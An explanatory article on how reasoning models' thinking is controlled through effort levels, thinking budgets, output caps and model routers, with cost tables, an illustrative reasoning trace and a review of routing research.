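# How AI systems decide how much to think: effort settings, model routers and underthinking

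## What does it mean for a model to think more or less?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate reasoning before its final answer. Depending on the question, that reasoning can range from nothing to more text than a long magazine article.

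Longer reasoning often improves the answer to a hard problem, but it always takes more compute. Every product that uses a reasoning model therefore needs a way to set how much reasoning each question gets. The amount depends partly on settings a developer or user picks, partly on software that chooses between models, and partly on tendencies the model learned in training. On a hard task, these can lead to under-delivery, meaning an answer worse or less complete than the same system could have produced with more compute or with better use of the same compute.

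"Thinking" is the industry's word for writing this intermediate text. It names a process of text generation and implies nothing about experience.

### Between the question and the answer

Each token that a model generates depends on all the text before it, including what the model itself has written, so the model can use an intermediate result in every later step. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Claude first writes that 1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, then that 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, then that 147 is exactly seven times 21. The last step gives the answer, 21. Anthropic writes that a model that answers in a single pass "has to get everything right on the ...".

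An ordinary language model can also show its working if a user asks, but a reasoning model is trained differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with GPT-5, describes training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards outputs that score well. Through this training, the models learn to refine their reasoning, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Trying different strategies is useful, but one of the failures described below occurs when this habit goes wrong.

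Users of commercial models mostly cannot read this text. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or nothing, and OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning. Customers do see how many tokens the reasoning used, and they pay for those tokens as output. A sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide shows 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, and one in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* shows 348, of which 312 were reasoning. In both, reasoning made up close to nine-tenths of the output.

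### What it costs

Thinking tokens are the hidden units of text that a model generates as reasoning before its answer. According to OpenAI, a single request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. They are the usual measure of test-time compute, which is the computation a system uses to answer a question, not the computation used to train it. The measure works because every token requires another run of the network.

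Token count is a rough measure of how much a model thinks. A token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one, so token counts are best compared within a single model. Some products also use computation that the length of one reasoning trace does not capture. For instance, the GPT-5 system card describes a "pro" version of the thinking model that uses parallel test-time compute, meaning computation that runs side by side instead of in one long sequence.

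Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same rate for thinking tokens as for output tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 500 thinking tokens would cost half a cent and 20,000 would cost 20 cents. A company that answers a million questions a day would pay $5,000 a day for thinking at the lower amount and $200,000 at the higher.

Real prices vary around that figure. The table prices the same two amounts of thinking at three standard rates from OpenAI's *Pricing* page. The token counts are still illustrative, since different models would use different numbers of tokens on the same question.

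| Model | Price per million output tokens | 500 thinking tokens | 20,000 thinking tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | 0.06 cents | 2.4 cents |
| GPT-5 | $10 | 0.5 cents | 20 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | 2.5 cents | $1.00 |

At these prices, 20,000 tokens from the cheapest of the three models cost slightly less than 500 from the most expensive, so the choice of model can affect the bill as much as the length of the reasoning.

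More thinking also means a longer wait, because a model generates its tokens in sequence and the answer comes after the reasoning. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures this wait as "time to first answer token", which its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* defines as the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer, including reasoning time. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens per second, 500 thinking tokens delay the answer by five seconds and 20,000 delay it by more than three minutes. A three-minute wait is far too long in a chat about dinner plans but negligible for a programmer who has already spent two days on a bug.

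### Where the amount gets decided

The choice of model comes before any reasoning. A developer usually names the model in the request, but in a consumer product, software may choose it. For example, GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT with a router, a component that reads each query and sends it to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model.

The effort setting is a named level, such as low, medium or high, that influences how much a model thinks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer one. Anthropic's *Effort* page calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A model on a low setting will still think about a sufficiently difficult problem, but less than it would on a higher setting.

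A thinking budget is the maximum number of thinking tokens the model may use. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking* page, Claude might not use all of a large budget, especially one above 32,000 tokens. Anthropic has since moved away from thinking budgets, and Claude Opus 4.7 and all Claude 5 models reject requests that set one.

Developers can still cap the total output, thinking and answer together, but this is a cruder control. Google's *Gemini thinking* page describes its version as a hard cutoff that does not change how the model allocates its thinking. If the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the customer can get an empty answer and still pay for the tokens.

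Within the limits these controls set, the length of the reasoning depends on the model itself. Reasoning ends when the model generates a marker that closes it, and the likelihood of that marker at any point depends on the model's training, the question and everything the model has written so far. People call this the model's "decision" to stop. In adaptive thinking, the standard mode on current Claude models, the model also decides whether to start. Anthropic notes that a simple factual question may get a direct reply with no thinking at all. Google similarly says that Gemini, by default, automatically adjusts its thinking to the complexity of the request.

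A hard question can get too little thinking at any of these four points. The router may have classified it as easy, or someone may have left the effort setting on low. A cap may have cut the reasoning off, or the model may have stopped too soon with plenty of room left. If the cap was the cause, the response is flagged as incomplete. The other three causes are hard to tell apart from outside, because the user sees a quick, confident, wrong answer in each case.

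### Three failures under one name

Short reasoning is also only part of the trouble. People use "underthinking" for at least three different failures, and the remedies differ.

Under-allocation means giving a task less compute than it needs, whether through a setting, a router or the model's own choice. For example, Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts, where the model carries out a task over many steps, the low effort setting makes Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and cheap model, more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check. Researchers can detect under-allocation by running the task again with more compute and seeing whether the result improves. They need many runs for this comparison because a model's answers vary from run to run.

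Underthinking, in the strict sense, is a model's tendency to abandon a promising line of reasoning too early. The term comes from *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It describes how the model uses its tokens, so even a long trace can show underthinking. Words like "alternatively" often mark a thought switch, the point where the model leaves one approach and starts another. Detecting underthinking requires reading the trace, which is one reason Wang and colleagues worked mainly with open models whose reasoning is visible.

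Effort decline is a pattern in which a model spends fewer thinking tokens as problems get harder, even though it has budget left. It can only be seen across many problems, not in a single answer. For example, a model might spend 3,000 tokens on easy problems, 9,000 on middling ones and 4,000 on the hardest, under a limit of 32,000 that it never comes near. That drop may well be under-allocation on the hardest problems. It may also be harmless, if the model could not have solved them with any number of tokens and stopping early only saved money. Underthinking can also occur without effort decline. The models that Wang and colleagues studied wrote more tokens on the harder problems in a set of competition mathematics problems.

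### Eight thousand tokens and still too little thought

A model can underthink even when it thinks at great length, as the following invented trace illustrates. The problem is to find the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026. Current models would solve it easily, but a reader can check every step.

- Tokens 1 to 300. The model lists the last two digits of the first powers of 7: 07, 49, 43. It notes that they may repeat. "Alternatively, I could use the binomial theorem."
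- Tokens 301 to 2,100. It rewrites 7 as 10 − 3 and starts to expand. The expansion calls for a large power of 3. "That looks messy. Maybe work with 4 and 25 separately."
- Tokens 2,101 to 4,600. It finds, after much checking, that the number leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. It never gets to 25. "Wait, Euler's theorem might be faster."
- Tokens 4,601 to 7,900. The theorem reduces the exponent from 2026 to 26. The model begins to multiply, loses confidence in its arithmetic and starts over twice.
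- Tokens 7,901 to 8,000. "The answer is probably 43."

The right answer is 49, and at token 300 the model needed only one more multiplication to find it. 43 times 7 is 301, so the next power ends in 01. After that the endings repeat every four powers, and 2026 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is the second ending in the list. Finishing the first idea might have taken another hundred tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the solution would have cost less than half a cent, compared with the 8 cents the model spent on a guess.

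If a low effort setting had instead led the model to write 07, 49, 43 and then answer 43 at token 250, it would have given the same wrong answer, but because of under-allocation. A higher setting would probably fix that. For the 8,000-token trace, a higher setting might only add more switches. Anyone who looked only at the token counts would conclude that the longer run had been given plenty of thought.

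Wang and colleagues give a real example similar to the invented trace. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, wrote a 7,681-token response that tried 25 approaches and ended in a guess, although the first approach, complete by token 411, could have led to the right answer. This matters because a model that switches between approaches that would all fail does not understand the problem, and persisting with one of them would not help.

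Papers do not always use these terms as we do here. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines underthinking as abnormally short reasoning, or none, on a question that requires it. In our terms that is under-allocation, and the 8,000-token trace would not qualify. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), a set of tests for both too much and too little thinking, applies the word to reasoning models that fall back on heuristics and also to models that have no thinking mode. Both uses are reasonable, but a remedy for one problem may not work for another. Discouraging thought switches cannot help a model that answered at once, and a bigger thinking budget may do little for one that keeps changing its approach.

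The opposite risk is overthinking, where the model keeps reasoning after it no longer helps. This wastes money and time and can also lower accuracy, as several studies reviewed in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found. Every method of allocating thought has to avoid overthinking as well as underthinking, because the obvious fix for underthinking, a high effort setting for every question, makes overthinking more likely.

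## How do effort settings and thinking budgets work?

An effort setting and a thinking budget each take one line of a developer's code, but they act on the model differently. An effort setting such as "low" works because the model learned in training to write less when that word is present. Software can't enforce "low", but it can enforce a thinking budget by counting tokens and stopping at the limit.

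### Following one request

Suppose a developer wants a model to check a long contract for clauses that contradict each other. The request names the model, includes the contract, sets the effort to low and caps the total output at 4,000 tokens.

The provider's server first checks the settings. Models accept different effort levels, and if a request asks for a level the model doesn't support, the server returns an error rather than substituting the nearest one. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, rejects any request that sets the effort to "none". If a request doesn't specify an effort level, the server uses the model's default.

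Next, the server turns the request into the text that the model will continue, which includes the effort level. This is easiest to see in gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, because anyone can run them and inspect the input. According to the gpt-oss model card, the level is a line of plain English, such as "Reasoning: low", in the instructions before the user's question.

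Claude's full input is not public, but Anthropic's advice on caching suggests something similar. A prompt cache stores the computation for the beginning of a prompt so that the server doesn't have to repeat it on the next turn. The cache works only while that beginning stays the same. Anthropic warns that changing the effort between requests can invalidate the cache, because the setting "shapes the rendered prompt".

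Once the model starts to generate, the word "low" can affect every token, including the marker that ends the reasoning, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes its levels as "relative allowances for thinking rather than strict token guarantees".

On Claude, the setting also affects tool calls, the model's requests for other software to run a search or edit a file. Anthropic writes that at lower effort, Claude tends to make fewer calls, combine several operations into one and begin without explaining a plan. The visible answer may stay about the same length. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers who want shorter replies to ask for them in the prompt, because effort barely changes reply length. In the contract example, the low-effort and high-effort reports could be equally long, even if the model did far less checking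 for the low-effort one.

The server counts tokens as the model generates them and stops the model if it reaches 4,000, even in mid-sentence. OpenAI marks the response as incomplete and gives the output limit as the reason. Claude's responses carry an equivalent flag, as Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* page explains. OpenAI's sample code caps a small programming task at 300 tokens and prints "Ran out of tokens during reasoning" if the model reaches the limit before producing any visible output.

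Developers can mostly avoid this by allowing more tokens. OpenAI recommends that developers first trying its models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Claude Opus 5 on its two highest effort levels. GPT-6 Astra can generate at most 128,000 tokens in one response, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page.

An output cap also does little to prevent a large bill in agent work, where a model calls tools over many steps. Anthropic points out that the cap applies to each request separately. Fifty requests capped at 4,000 tokens each can still use 200,000 in total.

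### Running out of tokens

When tokens run short, what the customer gets depends on which control is in use. Suppose a model without any limit would write 12,000 thinking tokens and then an 800-token answer.

- With an output cap of 10,000, the model stops while it is still reasoning. At $10 per million tokens, the customer pays 10 cents and gets no answer.
- With a strict thinking budget of 8,000, the software closes the reasoning at that point and the model writes its answer from two-thirds of the work.
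- With a low effort setting, the model might reason for 3,000 tokens, reach an ending of its own and answer.

Only the output cap produces a failure that a developer's code can catch and retry.

Commercial thinking budgets were never as strict as the one in this example. Anthropic calls its budget "a target rather than a strict cap". It sets a minimum of 1,024 tokens and suggests starting with 16,000 or more for complex tasks. Google's budgets for Gemini 2.5 Pro run from 128 to 32,768 tokens, and Google warns that the model might go over or under the budget. Setting the budget to −1 leaves the amount to the model.

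In sample programs in Google's cloud documentation, Gemini solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0 with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. The sample results in three programming languages show 886, 908 and 885 thinking tokens, which is a lot for an equation that a good pupil can factor at sight. These figures are illustrations, though, and don't show whether a smaller budget would have made the solution shorter.

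Google, like Anthropic, has moved from budgets to levels. It recommends levels for Gemini 3 and later models, and a request to these models that sets both a level and a budget returns an error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still accept a budget, but Anthropic warns in *Building with extended thinking* that a future release will remove it. Levels are more practical because developers rarely know in advance how many tokens a question needs, and a budget large enough for the hardest question in a batch is far too large for the rest. A level allows adaptive thinking, in which the model adjusts how much it thinks to each question.

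### The same word on different models

By late 2026, the large developers used almost the same names for effort levels. The table lists the levels for some of their current models and for gpt-oss.

| Developer | Model | Levels | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
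| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | low, medium, high | high |
| OpenAI (open weights) | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | low, medium, high | medium |

The same effort level can mean different things on different models. "High" is the top setting on Gemini but in the middle of the range on Claude. A level can also change between versions of one company's model. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 do different amounts of thinking at the same level, and it rates Sonnet 5 on medium as comparable to the older Sonnet 4.6 on high.

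The default effort level also differs between models. It is high for Claude Opus 5 and medium for Opus 5.5, so a developer who never set the effort and switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 by changing only the model name would drop one level without choosing to. Whether this harms the results depends on how the two models compare at those levels, which is why Anthropic advises developers to test every level again on their own tasks.

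Companies that host open models have to match their effort settings to each model's training. Tinfoil, for example, accepts only low, medium and high effort for gpt-oss, because the models' prompt format defines no other levels. On the same service, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro always reason and default to max effort.

OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode that is separate from effort. For example, a developer can run GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of GPT-6.1 Sol, in standard or pro mode and choose an effort level in either. OpenAI says pro mode does more model work for each answer, so the number of tokens used at medium effort in one mode is a poor guide to the number used at medium in the other.

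### Adding "Wait"

In January 2025, few open models had any control over the length of their reasoning. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) showed how to impose that control from outside the model, using a method called budget forcing.

To cut reasoning short, their software inserted the marker that ends it, and the model answered from whatever it had written so far. To extend reasoning, the software replaced the marker with the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop. The model then continued, often by checking its work. In one of their examples, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it counted again and found three.

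The researchers had fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 worked examples. Forced extension raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers out of 30. The gains soon stopped because the model began to repeat itself when "Wait" was added too many times.

Later work was more critical of extending reasoning by adding "Wait". In *It's Not That Simple*, Guojun Wu (2025) found that most of the apparent link between length and accuracy came from cutting reasoning short, which made answers worse. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results because the model could switch back and forth between solutions. This is not very surprising, since forced extension gives the model more tokens but no guidance on how to use them. It could also add to underthinking, because "Wait" is one of the words models use when they change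 their approach.

The other half of the method, forcing the reasoning to end, remained in use. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team used it to give its open models a strict thinking budget. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software inserts a sentence saying roughly that time is short and the model must answer now, then closes the reasoning. The team reported that the models could answer from unfinished reasoning without being trained to do so, apparently because their training had mixed examples with and without reasoning.

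Muennighoff and colleagues also tried telling the model in the prompt how many tokens to use. This failed because the model could not reliably count its own tokens. For a model to follow a token count or effort level in the prompt, it needs training to match the length of its output to that instruction.

### Learning what "low" means

Fine-tuning on examples is the simpler kind of training. A developer collects short and long solutions to the same questions, then adds "low" to the prompts for the short solutions and "high" to the prompts for the long ones. Training makes each response more likely after its prompt, so the model learns to associate each level with a length. The Qwen team did this with two settings, pairing prompts flagged for thinking with full reasoning and prompts flagged for no thinking with an empty reasoning section.

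Examples show the model what a short solution looks like, but the model may copy the brevity and lose the correctness. Reinforcement learning can reward both at once. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck added a requested number of thinking tokens to each question and scored each attempt with this formula:

reward = C − α × |T − n|

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the number of tokens requested, n is the number generated, and α is a small constant that sets the penalty for missing the target. If α is 0.0003, a correct answer that misses the target by 500 tokens gets a reward of 0.85. A correct answer that misses by 4,000 tokens gets −0.2, which is less than the 0 for a wrong answer of exactly the requested length. α therefore determines how much accuracy the training will give up to match the requested length.

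This formula penalises short attempts as well as long ones. That suits a request for an exact length, but nobody who sets the effort to high wants padding on an easy question. Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version that treats the number as a maximum. For named levels, a developer could instead charge a price for each token:

reward = C − λ × n

The per-token penalty λ would be high when the prompt sets effort to "low", and low when it sets effort to "high". More reasoning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the added penalty. If λ is 0.00002, another 5,000 tokens add a penalty of 0.1, so they must raise that chance by more than ten percentage points. If λ is a tenth of that, the threshold is one percentage point.

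If the model already gets an easy question right 99.5% of the time, another 5,000 tokens aren't worth either token penalty, because they could raise its accuracy by at most half a percentage point. On a harder question, where those tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 45%, they are worth the lower penalty but not the higher one. A model trained successfully on this reward would respond to a higher effort setting by thinking longer mainly where that helps. It would also learn to stop early on problems it has almost no chance of solving.

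OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they trained their own effort levels. Outsiders have to infer from the models' behaviour whether a higher setting redistributes effort in this way, lengthens reasoning on all questions alike, or only raises a limit that the reasoning on most questions never reaches.

### More room, or a different distribution?

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, looked for an answer by comparing models with people. They built on a finding by de Varda and colleagues that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote the most on the questions that people took longest to answer. Human response times thus give an outside measure of how demanding a question is. If a higher setting changed which questions get the most thought, the match with human times might improve or worsen.

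Hu and Wang ran both gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on 448 questions from six tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgements of logical consistency, relational puzzles and judgements about what caused an event in a short story. Between 24 and 310 people had answered the questions in each task. For each model, task and effort level, the researchers calculated the correlation between the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens and the logarithm of the human response time.

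The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and barely changed with the effort setting. On a transformed scale that makes correlations easier to average, the mean was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. Ranking the tasks by reasoning length also gave the same order at every effort level.

Token counts hardly changed either. In arithmetic, both models wrote about as much at high effort as at low. The changes were larger in the logic and relational tasks, where the models reasoned at greater length, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting acts as an upper limit, while training has already fixed how the model distributes its tokens among questions.

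Their best evidence for a fixed distribution comes from pairs of arithmetic problems that differ in only one respect, such as adding two numbers or three. The models used more tokens on the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons across the three effort levels, so they kept giving harder sums more reasoning even at low effort. The larger model also reproduced a subtle pattern seen in people, who slow down when a sum in digits requires carrying, but much less when the sum is in words.

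The claim about a ceiling is weaker. Hu and Wang point out that a stable correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length of the reasoning, and in arithmetic it didn't. Their test for "no effect" was also inconclusive. It gave Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43, and a value under one-third would count as moderate evidence that the setting makes no difference. They acknowledge this, and also that they tested only one family of models.

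A correlation between logarithms also misses some large changes. Suppose a model spends 100, 200 and 400 tokens on an easy, a medium and a hard question at low effort, then 100, 400 and 1,600 at high effort. The hard question's share of the total rises from 57% to 76%, but the correlation with human times stays the same, because each step up in difficulty still multiplies the tokens by a constant factor (two at low effort, four at high). The average token counts suggest that no change this large happened in these six tasks.

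The tasks themselves may explain much of the result. A model that can add two numbers in a few dozen tokens doesn't need a larger budget. The setting does change the length of reasoning on harder tasks. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss shows average reasoning length increasing from low to high effort on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. This increase fits equally well with a cap that only hard questions reach or a penalty on each token. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to look at the lengths of individual traces on hard problems. A cap should make many low-effort traces cluster just below some limit, whereas a penalty should shorten them by different amounts.

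The developers' own descriptions also don't settle whether an effort setting only limits how much a model can think or changes how much it thinks on every task. Google writes that its setting controls the "maximum depth" of reasoning, which sounds like a limit. OpenAI writes that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every level. Anthropic writes that lower effort reduces thinking even on hard problems, which sounds more like a change across all tasks.

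If the setting only limits how long a model can think, leaving it on high adds little cost because the model still thinks briefly about easy questions, and a low setting mainly harms answers to hard ones. If the setting changes how much the model thinks about every question, high effort adds cost throughout and can cause overthinking, which Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.7 at max on some tasks that call for structured output. For gpt-oss on easy questions, the evidence favours leaving the setting high. Developers who use another model for both easy and hard questions would have to test the settings on both kinds, or use a component that reads each question before choosing how to answer it.

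## How does a router decide which model answers?

A router has to pick a model before any model has attempted the question. It usually has only the query and the conversation so far, and from these it must predict whether an expensive model would do enough better than a cheap one to justify the extra cost. With one fast model and one slow model, the rule is to choose the slow one if

v × (p_slow − p_fast) > c_slow − c_fast

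Here p_slow and p_fast are each model's chance of answering the query correctly, c_slow and c_fast are the costs of running them, and v is the value of a correct answer in the same units as the costs. Dividing both sides by v gives the threshold that the gain in accuracy must exceed to justify the slow model. If the slow model costs 9 units more and a correct answer is worth 100, the slow model must raise the chance of success by more than 9 percentage points.

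The router estimates the two chances, but somebody has to choose v. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express the same choice as a weight λ between 0 and 1. They multiply each model's predicted accuracy by 1 − λ, subtract λ times its cost, and pick the model with the highest score. This also works for more than two models. Raising λ gives cost more weight, from none at λ = 0 to all of it at λ = 1.

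To stay within a budget, a provider can also calibrate its router to send a fixed share of expected queries to the strong model, as *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) explains. If that share is 5% and 10% of queries are hard, at least half of the hard ones will go to the weak model, however good the router's predictions are.

### A thousand queries

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 queries are hard. The fast model uses 1 unit of compute per query and solves 95% of the easy queries and 30% of the hard ones. The slow model uses 10 units per query and solves 97% of the easy queries and 80% of the hard ones. A router sends 70 of the hard queries and 45 (5%) of the easy ones to the slow model.

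| Policy | Correct answers | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast model for everything | 885 | 1,000 |
| Router | about 921 | 2,035 |
| Perfect router | 935 | 1,900 |
| Slow model for everything | 953 | 10,000 |

The router looks efficient. It gets 36 more correct answers than the fast model and uses 1,035 more units, or about 29 for each extra correct answer. Sending everything to the slow model would add another 32 correct answers, at about 250 more units each.

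The fast model solves only 9 of the 30 hard queries that the router missed, whereas the slow model would have solved 24. These queries are 3% of the traffic but produce more than a quarter of the wrong answers. Users can't tell that the router made a mistake, because the fast model's replies look the same whether the question was easy or hard.

All 15 lost answers are cases of under-allocation. The slow model also incorrectly answers 14 of the 70 hard queries it receives, and the router can't prevent those errors. Those questions may be too hard for the model, or it may have reasoned badly about them.

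Accuracy, the usual score for a classifier, hides most of this. The router labels 92.5% of the queries correctly as easy or hard, but a router that called every query easy would score 90%. Keeping a hard query on the fast model is also a much worse mistake than sending an easy one to the slow model. If a correct answer is worth 100 units, the first mistake loses 41 units on average, after counting the saving, and the second loses 7. The router should therefore choose the slow model whenever a query has more than about a 15% chance of being hard. A 50% threshold would leave many queries on the fast model that should go to the slow one.

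### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5's router

OpenAI launched a router with GPT-5 in August 2025 and later withdrew it. According to OpenAI's brief description, the router chose a model based on conversation type, complexity, tool needs and explicit intent, such as a user writing "think hard about this". OpenAI said it trained the router continuously on real signals, including when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and measured correctness.

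Paid users could bypass the router by selecting GPT-5 Thinking from a menu, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). Once users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" versions of the models handled their queries, so a hard question could go to a mini model just because the user had already asked many others.

The choice of model mattered even for short questions. On SimpleQA, a test of brief factual questions, run here without web access, the thinking model answered 55% correctly, the fast model 46% and the mini thinking model 22%. But the mini model gave fewer wrong answers than the full thinking model, 26% against 40%, because it declined to answer more often. ChatGPT can search the web, so the gaps in the product may have been smaller.

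OpenAI's description of the router leaves out most of what the formula needs. It doesn't give the threshold, the value placed on a correct answer, the share of queries that went to the thinking model or the router's error rate. It also doesn't specify what kind of model the router was, how OpenAI weighted the training signals, or whether server load or a user's subscription affected the choice. The system card's main evaluations test the fast and thinking models separately. Without the router's error rate, nobody outside OpenAI could use those results to calculate how accurate ChatGPT was in actual use.

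### Would the signals catch a mistake?

A user who can't see that an answer is wrong has no reason to switch models. In the invented example, the fast model gets 21 of the 30 missed hard queries wrong. If users notice one error in five and always switch when they do, about four of those errors lead to a switch. The other 26 queries look like successes for the fast model, although 17 of them got wrong answers. Training on this record would teach the router that such queries are easy.

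Switching is also a noisy signal, because people may change models when a reply is too slow or when they dislike its tone. The launch announcement describes the model menu as an option for paid users, so much of the evidence may have come from people who aren't typical of ChatGPT's users.

Preference rates share the main weakness of switching, because people can prefer a fluent wrong answer. OpenAI's tests suggest that errors are hard to spot. When it asked people to check factual claims that an automated grader had already assessed, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Ordinary users probably miss more errors than these people, who were deliberately checking facts.

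Automated judges can also overrate answers. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) had a language model grade answers to medical exam questions. It gave full marks to 88.8% of the largest model's answers, but only 83.3% chose the right option. Garg and Sagtani attribute the difference to the answers' confident, well-structured medical prose.

Measured correctness is the best of the three signals because it doesn't depend on what the user notices. It works well for math problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests, but it is much harder to obtain for a question about a rash or a tenancy agreement. OpenAI doesn't say how it measured correctness or for which queries.

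Even a perfect measurement would cover only the model that answered, so if the fast model fails, the record doesn't show whether the slow one would have succeeded. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns of a feedback loop when a router's past decisions become its training data. An operator could weaken the loop by sending a small random sample of queries to both models and comparing the answers. This costs extra but would reveal some mistakes that users never report. In its description, OpenAI doesn't say whether it did this.

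### From large savings to a plateau

Early research suggested that routing could greatly reduce costs. FrugalGPT, from 2023, used a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and a more expensive one takes over if the answer doesn't seem good enough. HybridLLM, from 2024, predicted a query's difficulty to choose between a small and a large model. RouteLLM, also from 2024, learned to make that choice from data on which answers people preferred. Garg and Sagtani cite cost reductions of up to 98% for FrugalGPT and more than half for RouteLLM.

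Unlike a pure router, a cascade can inspect an answer before deciding whether to use the slow model. In the invented example, a perfect checker would send the slow model only the 115 queries the fast model got wrong. If the slow model could solve everything the fast one could, the cascade would match the slow model's 953 correct answers at a cost of 2,150. Real checkers make mistakes, though, and every query sent to the slow model has to wait for both models.

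Later comparisons ran many routers through the same tests and found smaller savings. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers over 13 leading models on ten datasets, using the best single model, GPT-5, as the baseline. The best router was about 4% more accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms, and the largest cost saving at equal accuracy was 31.7%. HybridLLM and FrugalGPT had trouble saving money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it chose from its own set of models, which the researchers couldn't change.

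That baseline matters because a router can look good compared with a random choice of model, or with the most expensive model available, and still be worse than using one good model for everything.

In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) broke the results down by difficulty. They collected 8,400 queries and ran 42 models on each. They classed a query as easy if at least 20 models solved it and hard if at most four did. The table shows some of their results, with costs in dollars per 1,000 queries.

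| System | Correct, easy | Correct, hard | Cost, easy | Cost, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 27.5% | $5.68 | $35.73 |
| Azure Model Router (Microsoft) | 93.3% | 17.9% | $0.30 | $1.05 |
| Not Diamond (commercial) | 92.5% | 15.1% | $6.34 | $15.16 |
| vLLM Semantic Router (open source) | 95.3% | 8.7% | $1.56 | $1.87 |
| RouteLLM | 79.8% | 2.0% | $0.20 | $0.32 |

The GPT-5 row probably doesn't measure ChatGPT's router, because the researchers reached commercial systems through their programming interfaces, and OpenAI's gives developers direct access to the thinking model. The low scores on hard queries are also partly due to how "hard" was defined. Each router had different models to choose from, and RouteLLM, for instance, had only GPT-4o and the older Mixtral 8x7B.

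The costs are more revealing. Azure's router spent three and a half times as much on a hard query as on an easy one, while vLLM's spent only 20% more. Models write longer answers to harder questions, which raises the cost even when the router picks the same model, so vLLM's small increase suggests that its router barely distinguished between hard and easy queries.

### Why the routers end up so close together

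*The Routing Plateau* compares 21 routers on five benchmarks, the most routers of any of these comparisons. The top five differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points. Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model that will answer correctly if there is one.

One of the simplest methods was among the leaders on every benchmark. It is called k-nearest neighbours, and it works as follows.

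1. Software converts the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. The router finds the past queries closest to it, say ten of them.
3. It counts how many of the ten each model solved. If the fast model solved six and the slow one nine, the predicted gain is 30 percentage points.
4. It compares that gain with the threshold.

More elaborate routers predicted correctness hardly any better than this. Lu and colleagues argue that these routers mostly learn which models are good overall. On hard queries, the routers kept choosing the model with the best average even when a different one had the right answer. These queries made up 8.5% to 43.2% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

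Some of that gap has causes other than under-allocation. A "hard" query here is one that few of the available models answer correctly, and the one that does may be a cheap specialist. The main comparison also ignored cost, so routers gained nothing by choosing a cheaper model. They often sent the query to a strong model that got it wrong. The oracle also benefits from luck, since it gets credit whenever any model answers correctly. To check this, the researchers sampled ten answers from each model and took the majority result, and about 93% of the gap remained.

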